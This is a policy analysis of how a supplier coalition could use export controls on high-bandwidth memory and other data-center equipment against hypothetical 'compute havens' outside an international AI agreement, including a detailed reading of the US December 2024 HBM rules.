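# Memory, networking and power equipment as levers over AI compute havens

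## What is a compute haven, and what must it buy besides logic chips?

A compute haven is a state that stays outside an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) and hosts data centers for work that the agreement forbids or limits. The term is modeled on "tax haven". A company barred from training a certain kind of AI model at home could train it there, and the haven's own government could train such models too. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, most of which rely on controlling computing hardware. None is in force, so compute havens are still hypothetical.

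A single outsider may be enough to defeat the purpose of an agreement to halt AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work toward AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They estimate that if those two countries stopped without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

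Signatories could put pressure on a holdout through the usual means, from diplomacy to economic sanctions, and could also refuse to sell it equipment. The states that agree to refuse form a supplier coalition. This coalition need not match the list of signatories, because a signatory that makes no relevant equipment has nothing to withhold, and a manufacturing state that never signed can defeat the refusal by selling to the holdout.

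Most of the debate so far has concerned logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. But a data center also needs memory, network switches, optical parts, transformers and generators. All of these have been in short supply, so governments might be able to use them as levers too.

### Why a state would host forbidden computing

The obvious motives for becoming a compute haven are money and ambition. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a commentary by the Washington think tank CSIS on a US chip-export rule that the government has since rescinded, lists Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the states that had staked their AI ambitions on getting more computing power. These states want to host data centers, but that is a long way from being ready to defy an agreement. Still, holding out becomes more valuable as other states sign, because customers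 for the forbidden work have fewer places left to go.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe the wider pattern as a race to the bottom, in which states that expect lax rules to give their firms an edge may compete to loosen them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that AI developers could shift their workloads to a jurisdiction with lower standards, and they would not have to move their offices to do so.

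It is hard to judge how strongly weak rules would attract AI development, partly because some of those who warn about it have a stake in the matter. OpenAI has predicted that "regulatory arbitrage", or moving to wherever the rules are weakest, will send AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the company was arguing at the time that even modest compliance requirements could harm national security.

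Some states might refuse on political grounds. Scher and colleagues propose that an executive council govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. A middle power may not want to give those two countries control over its AI policy.

A sizable haven would not be secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements, reports that satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW). But a haven can keep operating after it is found, because inspectors have no right of entry there and the members' licensing rules don't apply outside their own borders. Members do control the equipment they export. Export controls are therefore among the few tools that can prevent a build-up of computing power, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues.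 The United States already attaches conditions to AI chip sales abroad. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a program that lets preapproved data center operators buy the chips if they accept rigorous compliance measures.

The export controls that Koopmanschap and Barten found in the eight proposals cover chips and chip-making machines. This is a sensible start because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic. But the controls come late, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips already in existence, about 3.4 million of them held by smaller companies and unknown owners, and a large haven site needs only tens of thousands. Buyers also adapt. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relays an earlier finding that actors who lose access to the best chips turn to smuggling, uncontrolled chips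 and rented machines, and in time to larger quantities of weaker chips. Relying on weaker chips makes a site's other equipment more important, because the site needs more network links and usually more electricity to do the same work.

### From the power plant to the processor

To train a large AI model, thousands of processors repeat the same cycle. Each works through its share of the data, calculates how the model's internal numbers should change, and combines its result with the others' before the next cycle begins. Following the data through this cycle, and then following the electricity, shows what the haven must buy.

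A haven's calculations run on accelerators, which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia GPUs or Huawei Ascends. An accelerator's logic chip can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it in the same package. A finished accelerator already contains its HBM, so refusing to sell memory hurts a haven only if the haven or its supplier makes its own accelerators.

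Results then have to reach the other accelerators. Within one rack or a few neighboring racks, they travel over a scale-up network of very fast, short links. A scale-out network joins the racks into a single cluster through switches, which forward data from one port to another. Copper cable can carry such fast signals only a few meters, so longer links use optical fiber, with an optical transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light.

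A generator, often driven by a gas turbine, produces the electricity at a distant power station or on the site. Large power transformers raise the voltage for transmission across the grid and lower it at the data center's substation. Switchgear isolates faults and routes the power through smaller transformers to the racks. Nearly all of the power becomes heat, and the cooling equipment that removes this heat draws on the same supply.

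Companies outside AI also buy much of this equipment. Steelworks buy transformers and telephone companies buy transceivers, so a haven's order for these may look ordinary, unlike an order for 60,000 accelerators.

### Shortages and chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of supply controlled by so few parties that they can deny it to a chosen buyer. Writers on AI supply often call any scarce part a chokepoint, but some parts are only in shortage, meaning that demand exceeds supply. A shortage raises prices and waiting times for everybody but gives nobody control over who is served.

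Transformers are in short supply. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* put the average US lead time, the wait between order and delivery, at about 128 weeks for large power transformers in July 2026. Some utilities were paying to reserve factory slots long before their projects had approval, and a haven with cash can do the same. The queue delays every buyer, so a government can't single out a haven through the queue alone. The queue's real length is also unclear, because analysts suspect that buyers are booking the same capacity with several suppliers at once.

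A shortage can still make a refusal easier. A manufacturer with years of orders loses little by turning one customer away, because the next in line takes the slot. Long lead times also give governments a chance to notice the order. But high prices fund new factories, and the coalition needs the consent of each new manufacturer.

The theory of how states exploit chokepoints owes much to the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). In *Weaponised interdependence*, they argue that businesses seeking efficiency tend to route their dealings through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it for political ends. The state can monitor what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as a network position that gives its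 holder a bargaining advantage over others.

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative headquartered near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and a bank without access had no comparable way to deal with the others. Although SWIFT is based in Europe, the European Union could direct it only when member states agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, and they did so under prodding from Washington. Farrell and Newman conclude that to control a hub, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that can give it orders. Where the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

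They acknowledge two limits. The oil market has too many sellers to offer a single point of control. Targets also adapt. When Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, Germany began developing wireless.

Data center equipment fits this account only in part. SWIFT is a service that its operators can withdraw at any time, whereas a haven keeps the transformers it received before a dispute began. Farrell and Newman themselves doubt that their argument extends to commodities that come from many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. The panopticon effect may carry over better than the chokepoint effect. If a rival would fill the order, a manufacturer cannot block a haven's purchase, but it can still report the request.

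*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026, Council on Foreign Relations) offers a more recent and useful standard for physical goods. It defines a true chokepoint by three conditions: one country or a group of close allies has a dominant share of supply, typically near 90%; the target can find no substitute in the short term; and the holder can inflict far more pain than it suffers. Medical masks did not meet the second condition. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when China curbed exports, American shelves emptied. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, so the shortage, though severe, gave China no lasting hold.

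### Five tests for an input

Adapted to a haven's purchases, these ideas come down to five questions about any piece of equipment.

1. *Who holds the supply?* The count has to include every capable manufacturer and every state with legal power over one. Fishman's 90% describes pressure on a whole national economy, which cannot live on the remaining tenth. A haven can. One data center is a tiny customer, so a coalition that controls 90% of world output may leave the haven all it needs.

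2. *Would the holders cooperate?* A government may lack the legal power to stop a sale, as the United States, on Farrell and Newman's account, lacked the institutions to make its internet companies cut other countries off. It may also have the power and decline to use it, out of friendship with the haven or distrust of the coalition.

3. *What substitutes exist, and how soon?* A substitute can be a rival product, an older or used one, or a way of working that needs less of the item. Time matters as much as existence. Fishman gives nine years as the typical wait before a new rare-earth mine produces anything, against the two years in which the US Treasury Secretary hoped to break China's hold on the supply chain.

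4. *Does the buyer need the item once or continually?* For something that lasts decades, denial works only before delivery. Spare parts, repairs and software updates can keep a supplier's hold alive for longer.

5. *What does denial cost the supplier?* Lost sales are the smaller part of this in some markets. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024, while by the US Geological Survey estimate that Fishman cites, a 30% disruption in the supply of one of them, neodymium, would cost the US economy more than $600 billion. Retaliation can cost far more than the sales, and Farrell, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, warns that other powers now have chokepoints of their own to use against the United States.

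A single willing seller outside the coalition can spoil an otherwise strong lever, so a bad answer about who holds the supply outweighs good answers to the other four questions. How much those four matter depends on what the coalition wants. Fishman separates measures meant to weaken a target from measures meant to change its policy. A coalition should refuse sales early if it wants to keep a haven's data center from running, but it may prefer to threaten a refusal if it wants the haven to sign the agreement. The threat is most useful while the haven still depends on future deliveries, and it no longer works once the haven has received equipment it needs to buy only once.

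### The example site

The tests are easier to apply to a definite set of purchases. Imagine a haven data center with 65,536 accelerators, a number (2 to the 16th power) that keeps the arithmetic of networks simple. Assume that each accounts for 1.5 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the servers and the network:

65,536 × 1.5 kW ≈ 98 MW of computing load.

Cooling and electrical losses bring the total to about 125 MW, about 1.27 times the load without them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Those ratios would put the example site between 118 and 138 MW. The 1.5 kW per accelerator is also an assumption, but a realistic one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists Huawei's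 data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW with about 112,000 Ascend accelerators, or about 1.5 kW each.

The example site is modest by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI ranks data centers by IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs, without cooling. In September 2026 it ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 first, at an estimated 946 MW. By November a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle had passed Colossus 2, with about 1,037 MW. The example site has roughly a tenth of the IT power of either. Its total demand is nearly a sixth of the average draw of the city of San Diego. Its size would not be unusual. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 MW that developers have announced since early 2021, though not all will be built.

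The gap in computing capacity is wider if the haven has to use Chinese accelerators. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, and lists Horinger at about 81,000. With the same performance per accelerator as Horinger, the example site would have about 47,000. That is around half the capacity Epoch AI records for the world's largest sites in August and September 2024, and about 4% of Colossus 2's.

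It is still far more than a strict agreement would allow. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 47,000 of them running at 40% of peak would perform about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ per second. At that rate, the example site would cross the limit in about fifteen hours.

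## What is high-bandwidth memory, and who can make it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips, the same basic kind that laptops and phones use as working memory, but it has far more connections to the processor. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (February 2026), HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

### Why accelerators wait for data

For decades processors have sped up much faster than memory. In 1994 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named the resulting problem the "memory wall". Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second but reads only about 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its HBM. To keep the processor fully busy, each byte has to be used in about 300 operations.

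Training usually comes close to this, because the processor applies the same weights (the model's internal numbers) to thousands of words at once. This is harder when running a finished model, because a language model produces its answer one token (roughly a word) at a time, and the processor has to read the weights again for every token. If each weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, the chip does one operation per byte, or about 0.3% of what it could do. Operators raise this figure by answering many users together, so that each reading of the weights serves them all.

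Slow memory therefore hurts a haven more when it runs a model than when it trains one. But the difference is narrowing, because much of today's training has the model generate long answers and learn from the results.

### How manufacturers build a stack

A manufacturer starts with DRAM dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Thousands of narrow, metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias run through each die and carry signals from one layer to the next. According to Zakaria's late-2025 analysis, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, the holes are 3 to 5 micrometers wide and less than 100 micrometers deep.

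Samsung and Micron then bond the dies by pressing and heating them together one at a time, with a film between them. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a molding compound. This method is quicker and carries heat away better, but thin dies warp more easily. Heat matters because, according to Zakaria, HBM failures are the leading cause of AI chip failures.

Stacks have grown from four dies to as many as sixteen, and each added layer increases the risk of a defect that ruins the whole stack. If 95% of bonds succeed, a stack with eight bonds works about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and a stack with twelve works only 54% of the time. The leading companies struggle with this too. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports cracked dies, overheating and lost output in twelve-layer stacks of HBM4, the newest generation on sale.

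The base die at the bottom of the stack routes signals between the memory and the processor and sets the upper limit on bandwidth. Memory companies used to make it with their own DRAM processes, but for HBM4 they have begun to use the more advanced processes of logic chips. Zakaria finds that Micron kept a memory process for its HBM4 base die and ended up with a slower product than its rivals. Micron has turned to TSMC for the next version. The best HBM therefore depends partly on the same logic factories that make the accelerators.

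Finally, a packaging plant mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. Because the distance is so short, the designers can afford a thousand or more parallel connections per stack. Bandwidth is the number of connections times the speed of each, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. For HBM3E:

1,024 × 9.6 gigabits per second ÷ 8 ≈ 1,229 gigabytes (GB) per second.

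| Generation | Data connections | Gigabits per second on each | GB per second per stack | Usual capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 16 GB |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 16–24 GB |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | up to 9.6 | 1,229 | 24–36 GB |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 (the standard) | 2,048 | 36–48 GB |

Products can run faster than the standard specifies. Samsung's HBM4 runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). That works out to about 3,000 GB per second for a stack.

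### Three suppliers in a seller's market

Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron. As of February 2026, AI Frontiers put their combined share of HBM wafer production at 97%. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

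Samsung may have taken the lead since. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue for the third quarter at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. The estimate is based on regional export statistics (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The order of the two hardly matters for a supplier coalition, since both are subject to the South Korean government. Korean companies took more than four-fifths of HBM revenue, so Washington could not enforce a refusal to supply HBM unless South Korea cooperated or US law applied to Korean goods.

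All three companies are also short of memory to sell. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from all types of DRAM was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments measured in bits grew only about 4%, so almost all of the increase came from higher prices, according to the Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). In August 2026, 鲍's *存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份* relayed a report by the trade paper DigiTimes that the three had allocated all their DRAM and HBM capacity for 2027. Buyers were typically getting 60 to 70% of what they wanted.

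It is uncertain how long the shortage will last. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reported in October that the company expects the shortage to continue through 2030, and *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) adds that it has sold out through 2029. As a seller, SK Hynix has reasons to encourage early orders, so outside estimates deserve more weight. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to start production in 2028, and in June Wang and colleagues thought DRAM would remain undersupplied, potentially until 2028.

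AI Frontiers traced the rise in memory prices in late 2025 to manufacturers switching production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM. By autumn 2026 that explanation was no longer sufficient. HBM revenue had nearly doubled in a year, but revenue from DDR, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, had grown by 500%. Counterpoint attributes much of this growth to AI agents, which use conventional server processors as well as accelerators. HBM prices had fallen over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, though Counterpoint expected them to rise sharply in 2027. When SK Hynix's HBM4 was delayed, the company switched some capacity to ordinary DRAM.

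The HBM shortage and the concentration of supply in three companies reinforce each other. These companies decide who gets the scarce stacks, and turning away a suspect customer costs them almost nothing. Wang and colleagues expect the tight market to make them less willing to risk breaking export controls on sales to China. The companies would become more willing to take that risk if new factories created a glut.

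### How far China has come

China's main DRAM manufacturer is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016 with heavy backing from the city of Hefei. Counterpoint put its share of world DRAM revenue at 10% in the second quarter of 2026 and 9% in the third. But CXMT earned about 99% of its 2025 revenue from ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it devoted only about 5,000 of its roughly 265,000 wafers a month to HBM.

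Reports of CXMT's progress in 2026 seem to conflict, mostly because they use "production" for different things. On August 31 The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this "risk production", the industry's term for trial runs on an unproven process, and said mass production was possible in 2027. On October 28 Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production, a later step, within two months.

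On December 7, EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) described CXMT's HBM3E production as under way, but showed little sign of independent reporting. None of these accounts describes volume production, and Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found in late November that no Chinese manufacturer had reached it. The evidence best supports the view that CXMT was producing HBM3E on a small scale at the end of 2026.

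Two unnamed sources told Reuters that 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips are usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said that in tests the product performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. In June, Wang and colleagues had estimated a similar yield of about 25% for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, by multiplying modeled yields of 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking and packaging. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because one figure comes from a model and the other from anonymous sources, and they describe different products.

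CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit its HBM production. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and at a better margin. Wang and colleagues still expect the Chinese government to push the company toward HBM, and forecast that CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers will rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

Huawei also announced "proprietary" HBM in September 2025. Downing reports that by November 2026 it was shipping such memory without naming the source. AI Frontiers suggested that CXMT might make it, or Huawei itself with partners. The source matters to a coalition because an undisclosed factory would mean that estimates based on CXMT alone are too low, whereas repackaged foreign memory from Huawei's stockpiles would eventually run out. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to depart from the industry's HBM standard, which could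 let them recover some of the lost bandwidth.

CXMT still depends on foreign tools. Its lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, are mostly stockpiled models from the Dutch company ASML. It also uses equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. According to an analysis cited in AI Frontiers, CXMT probably had enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which expansion would become harder.

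Zakaria finds that this dependence varies by tool. Chinese companies can already make suitable tools for etching the vertical connections, and at the time of writing no export control covered bonding equipment. Lithography is the strongest barrier. CXMT can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns in one pass, but it can use older machines to print them in several passes, as Micron did for several generations. Zakaria therefore expects CXMT to eventually make a weaker version of HBM4, with about 10% less bandwidth if it uses a memory process for the base die, but to have great difficulty with the next generation.

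### An input to chip making

Huawei's Ascend 910C carries eight stacks of HBM. With the same number on each accelerator, the example site needs

65,536 × 8 = 524,288 stacks.

The haven would probably never order an HBM stack itself. HBM goes to the company that designs the accelerator or to its packaging plant, and once the stacks are mounted on the interposer, they are part of the processor. If the haven can get finished accelerators, a refusal to sell it HBM has no effect on it. If a stack fails, the haven will need a new accelerator, because it can't swap the memory as it could in a desktop computer.

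Denying HBM therefore affects a haven through its supplier. If a coalition withholds memory from an accelerator company, the company can make fewer accelerators, and the haven pays more or waits longer for them. There is good evidence that this happens. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei and three other Chinese companies had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50% as memory costs hampered their efforts to expand production.

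The same arrangement makes HBM easy to trace. Only a few dozen companies use loose stacks, and in September 2026 a single country, Malaysia, which is a center of chip packaging, received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports. An order from a packaging plant unknown to accelerator companies would stand out.

But limiting total output is a poorly targeted way to constrain one haven. Suppose that a wafer holds about 500 HBM dies, which is plausible for dies of this size, and that CXMT's overall yield is 25%. Each wafer then supplies 125 good dies, enough for about 15 or 16 eight-layer stacks, so the example site needs roughly 34,000 wafers. That is nearly seven months of output at CXMT's estimated HBM capacity for the end of 2025, but only about five weeks at the 30,000 wafers a month that Wang and colleagues project for the end of 2026.

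The projection may be too high, because CXMT had not reached volume production as of November. But a February forecast from AI Frontiers supports a similar conclusion. AI Frontiers expected China to make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100, though it called the number highly uncertain. The example site would use about 11% of those accelerators.

China could thus equip a haven of this size with its own memory long before it caught up with SK Hynix, if it were willing to let its own companies go short. Whether it would do so depends on Beijing's policy and very little on the yields at Hefei. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, China would help lead the coalition, leaving no large supplier of HBM-equipped accelerators outside the coalition for a haven to buy from. If China stayed outside, withholding HBM would make Chinese accelerators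 scarcer and keep their memory a generation or more behind, but the coalition could not limit those effects to the haven.

A haven could also try to have its own accelerators made. It would then have to order HBM itself, so a refusal by the three companies would affect it directly. But it would also need an advanced logic factory to make the processor, and in most cases it would already be unable to get one to do so. The refusal would then be a second barrier.

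### What could replace HBM

Accelerator designers have alternatives to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but each means giving up bandwidth, capacity or certainty. Eight stacks of HBM3E deliver up to 9,800 GB per second and hold 192 to 288 GB.

Gaming graphics cards use GDDR memory. Its chips sit on the circuit board around the processor and need no stacking or interposer. Each connection is very fast, but a board only has room for a few hundred. A wide design with 512 connections at 28 gigabits per second reaches about 1,800 GB per second, or 18% of the HBM figure. When memory speed limits a model's output, an accelerator with GDDR would produce text about a fifth as fast as one with HBM. Training would slow down less from the lower memory speed. But GDDR cards also hold less data, so the haven would have to spread a large model over more processors and send more traffic between them.

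LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, is slower still. With 512 connections at 8.5 gigabits per second each, it gives about 540 GB per second, less than 6% of the HBM figure. It is cheap to run and designers can fit a lot of it, so it suits models too large for other memory when speed matters little. Its great advantage for a haven is that CXMT already makes it in bulk, so the three HBM companies can't control the supply. The shortage still raises its price. Revenue from LPDDR grew by almost 400% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

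Other designers put the memory on the processor itself. The American company Cerebras builds a processor the size of a dinner plate with 44 GB of on-chip memory, which delivers about 21 million GB per second, roughly two thousand times the bandwidth of the eight stacks. The drawback is limited capacity, since a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need 23 of these processors just to hold the weights. On-chip memory also takes up area on the most advanced logic wafers, so a haven that chose it to avoid relying on the memory companies would depend even more on TSMC.

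Custom 3D DRAM is the least proven of the options. It is meant to move data quickly without a standard HBM stack by joining memory and logic in a single three-dimensional chip. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) relays a Korean report from July 2026 that Chinese companies have developed several sample chips and have customer projects under way. SK Hynix and Samsung are moving cautiously because success could undercut their existing business. Nobody has yet shown that such chips can match HBM in running AI models, and their cost and yield in volume production are unknown.

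## What did the US memory controls of December 2024 do, and did they work?

In December 2024 the United States began restricting exports of HBM to slow China's production of AI accelerators. The restriction is part of *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exporting civilian goods with military uses.

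BIS reasoned that an advanced processor is wasted without memory to match, and that Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM. The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but companies had until December 31 to comply with the part on memory. It is the best available test of memory as a lever, although it targeted China, a large country with its own chip industry, which a haven may not have.

### What counts as controlled memory

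The EAR sort sensitive goods into numbered classes. Class 3A090 already contained advanced AI chips, and the rule added a new paragraph, 3A090.c, for memory. It covers any stack with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB per second per square millimeter, which is the stack's bandwidth divided by the area it takes up. An HBM3E stack measures roughly 11 millimeters on each side, so its density is

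1,229 GB per second ÷ 121 mm² ≈ 10.2,

or about five times the threshold. The same calculation for other kinds of memory, with approximate areas, gives:

| Memory | GB per second | Area in mm² | Density | Position under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stack | 1,229 | 121 | 10.2 | controlled |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | controlled |
| HBM2E stack | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | controlled |
| Early HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | controlled, but an exception may apply |
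| GDDR7 graphics memory chip | 112 | 168 | 0.7 | outside 3A090.c |

When BIS wrote the rule, every HBM stack in production exceeded the threshold. BIS chose density because designers could have got around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. The rule also covers stacks that don't follow the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer can't escape it by changing the design slightly. But GDDR and LPDDR, which are slower types of memory that could replace HBM, fall well below the limit.

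### An exception that requires counting

Some older HBM can still go to China without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* applies to stacks with a density below 3.3. In the table, only early HBM2 is below that limit, and faster versions of HBM2 have a density of about 3.3.

The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes South Korea and Japan. It must sell the memory to the company that designed the finished chip and ship it directly to the packaging plant. Distributors may not take part, and the finished chip must stay below the performance limits for AI processors.

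The tracking duties depend on who owns the packaging plant. A plant owned by a company from the United States or a partner country confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number it shipped. If the two differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the difference before sending anything more to that plant or designer. If it can't, it must report the difference to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

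For an order the size of the example site's, 1% would be a small leak of about 5,200 stacks, enough for 655 accelerators. Scrap is the harder problem, because a packaging plant may spoil more than 1% of its stacks through ordinary defects, and the exporter then has to tell spoiled stacks from diverted ones.

The exception covers too little modern memory to affect trade much. But a supplier coalition could adopt its procedure to keep selling HBM to packaging plants in places it doesn't fully trust, because the seller must account for each stack until it is built into a known product.

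### How a US rule reaches Korean memory

Most HBM comes from South Korea, and the United States ordinarily has no authority over what a Korean company sells to a Chinese one. It claims authority through foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools.

Suppose SK Hynix makes a stack in Icheon, South Korea, and wants to sell it to a company in Shenzhen. If the factory uses qualifying American machines, or machines built with American technology, the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing brings the stack under the EAR. Because the stack belongs to class 3A090.c and is going to China, SK Hynix needs a license from BIS, which reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

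The claim rests on how widely the industry uses American tools. In a related part of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that these tools are so common in chip factories that exporters can presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one. A memory manufacturer could avoid the claim only by removing American tools from its factories, which would take years and leave it with worse equipment.

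A foreign direct product rule works best on companies that depend on the country that wrote it. SK Hynix and Samsung comply because they have much to lose in the United States, including the supply of machines for their own factories. CXMT also uses American tools, and the rule covers transfers within China, so CXMT probably needs a US license, legally, to sell HBM to Huawei. But BIS has little means of making it apply for one.

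### Controls on the tools for making HBM

Blocking imports would achieve little if China could quickly equip itself to make HBM, so the same rule tightened controls on chip-making machines. It created two more foreign direct product rules. One covers certain advanced machines going to China and other embargoed countries. The other covers a wider range of equipment for named companies on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations that need special licenses.

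Both rules go further than the one for memory. They can apply to a foreign machine just because it contains a chip made with American technology. Since practically all modern machines contain chips, AI Frontiers concludes that the rules effectively cover the whole supply chain outside China. BIS then exempted much of that supply chain. Companies based in countries with similar export controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, remain largely subject to their own governments' controls.

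BIS also redefined "advanced-node" DRAM. The label matters because US rules restrict what anyone may supply to a factory that makes advanced-node chips in China. The old definition depended on the spacing of circuit features (a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less), so a manufacturer could pack in more memory by stacking dies without crossing the line. Under the new one, DRAM is advanced if each memory cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometers or if the chip or stack holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. A 16 GB HBM3 stack holds 128 gigabits on about 121 square millimeters:

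128 ÷ 121 ≈ 1.06 gigabits per square millimeter.

That is more than three times the limit, even if none of the dies would exceed it alone.

The controls had gaps from the start. AI Frontiers points out that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China older immersion lithography machines, and that the rule did not cover equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins dies without the usual solder bumps and will probably be needed for later generations of HBM.

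### Whom the rule covers, and why it misses most havens

HBM going to Macau or to Country Group D:5 requires a license. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The requirement also covers deliveries elsewhere if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. BIS presumes approval when the recipient is in China but belongs to a company from outside the group.

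Exports of HBM to other destinations normally need no license. None of the six states that the CSIS commentary named as eager for more computing power is in D:5. The 2024 rule kept a wider list of destinations for finished accelerators, which includes two of the six, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It expressly did not apply that list to HBM shipped separately, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi could need permission to import an Nvidia accelerator but not the memory that goes into one.

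BIS drew the line there because it was worried about countries that could build accelerators, and few countries outside D:5 both have that ability and would alarm Washington by using it. A haven would most likely buy finished accelerators, in which case it would face only the controls on accelerators.

An amendment to reach a haven that wanted to make its own accelerators would be short. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already has worldwide scope, which BIS kept in its most recent revision, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Korean memory on its way to the haven is therefore already under US jurisdiction, and all that is missing is a license requirement. BIS would have to

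1. add the haven by name to the destinations for which 3A090.c requires a license (section 742.6 of the EAR);
2. extend the matching rule on ownership (section 744.23) to companies with headquarters in the haven, so that they could not buy through a subsidiary elsewhere;
3. state that it will presume denial for both.

Putting the haven in Country Group D:5 would have much the same effect on memory, but it would add many unrelated restrictions, and countries are normally placed in that group after an arms embargo. The narrower amendment is easier to defend to allies and easier to withdraw if the haven joins the agreement.

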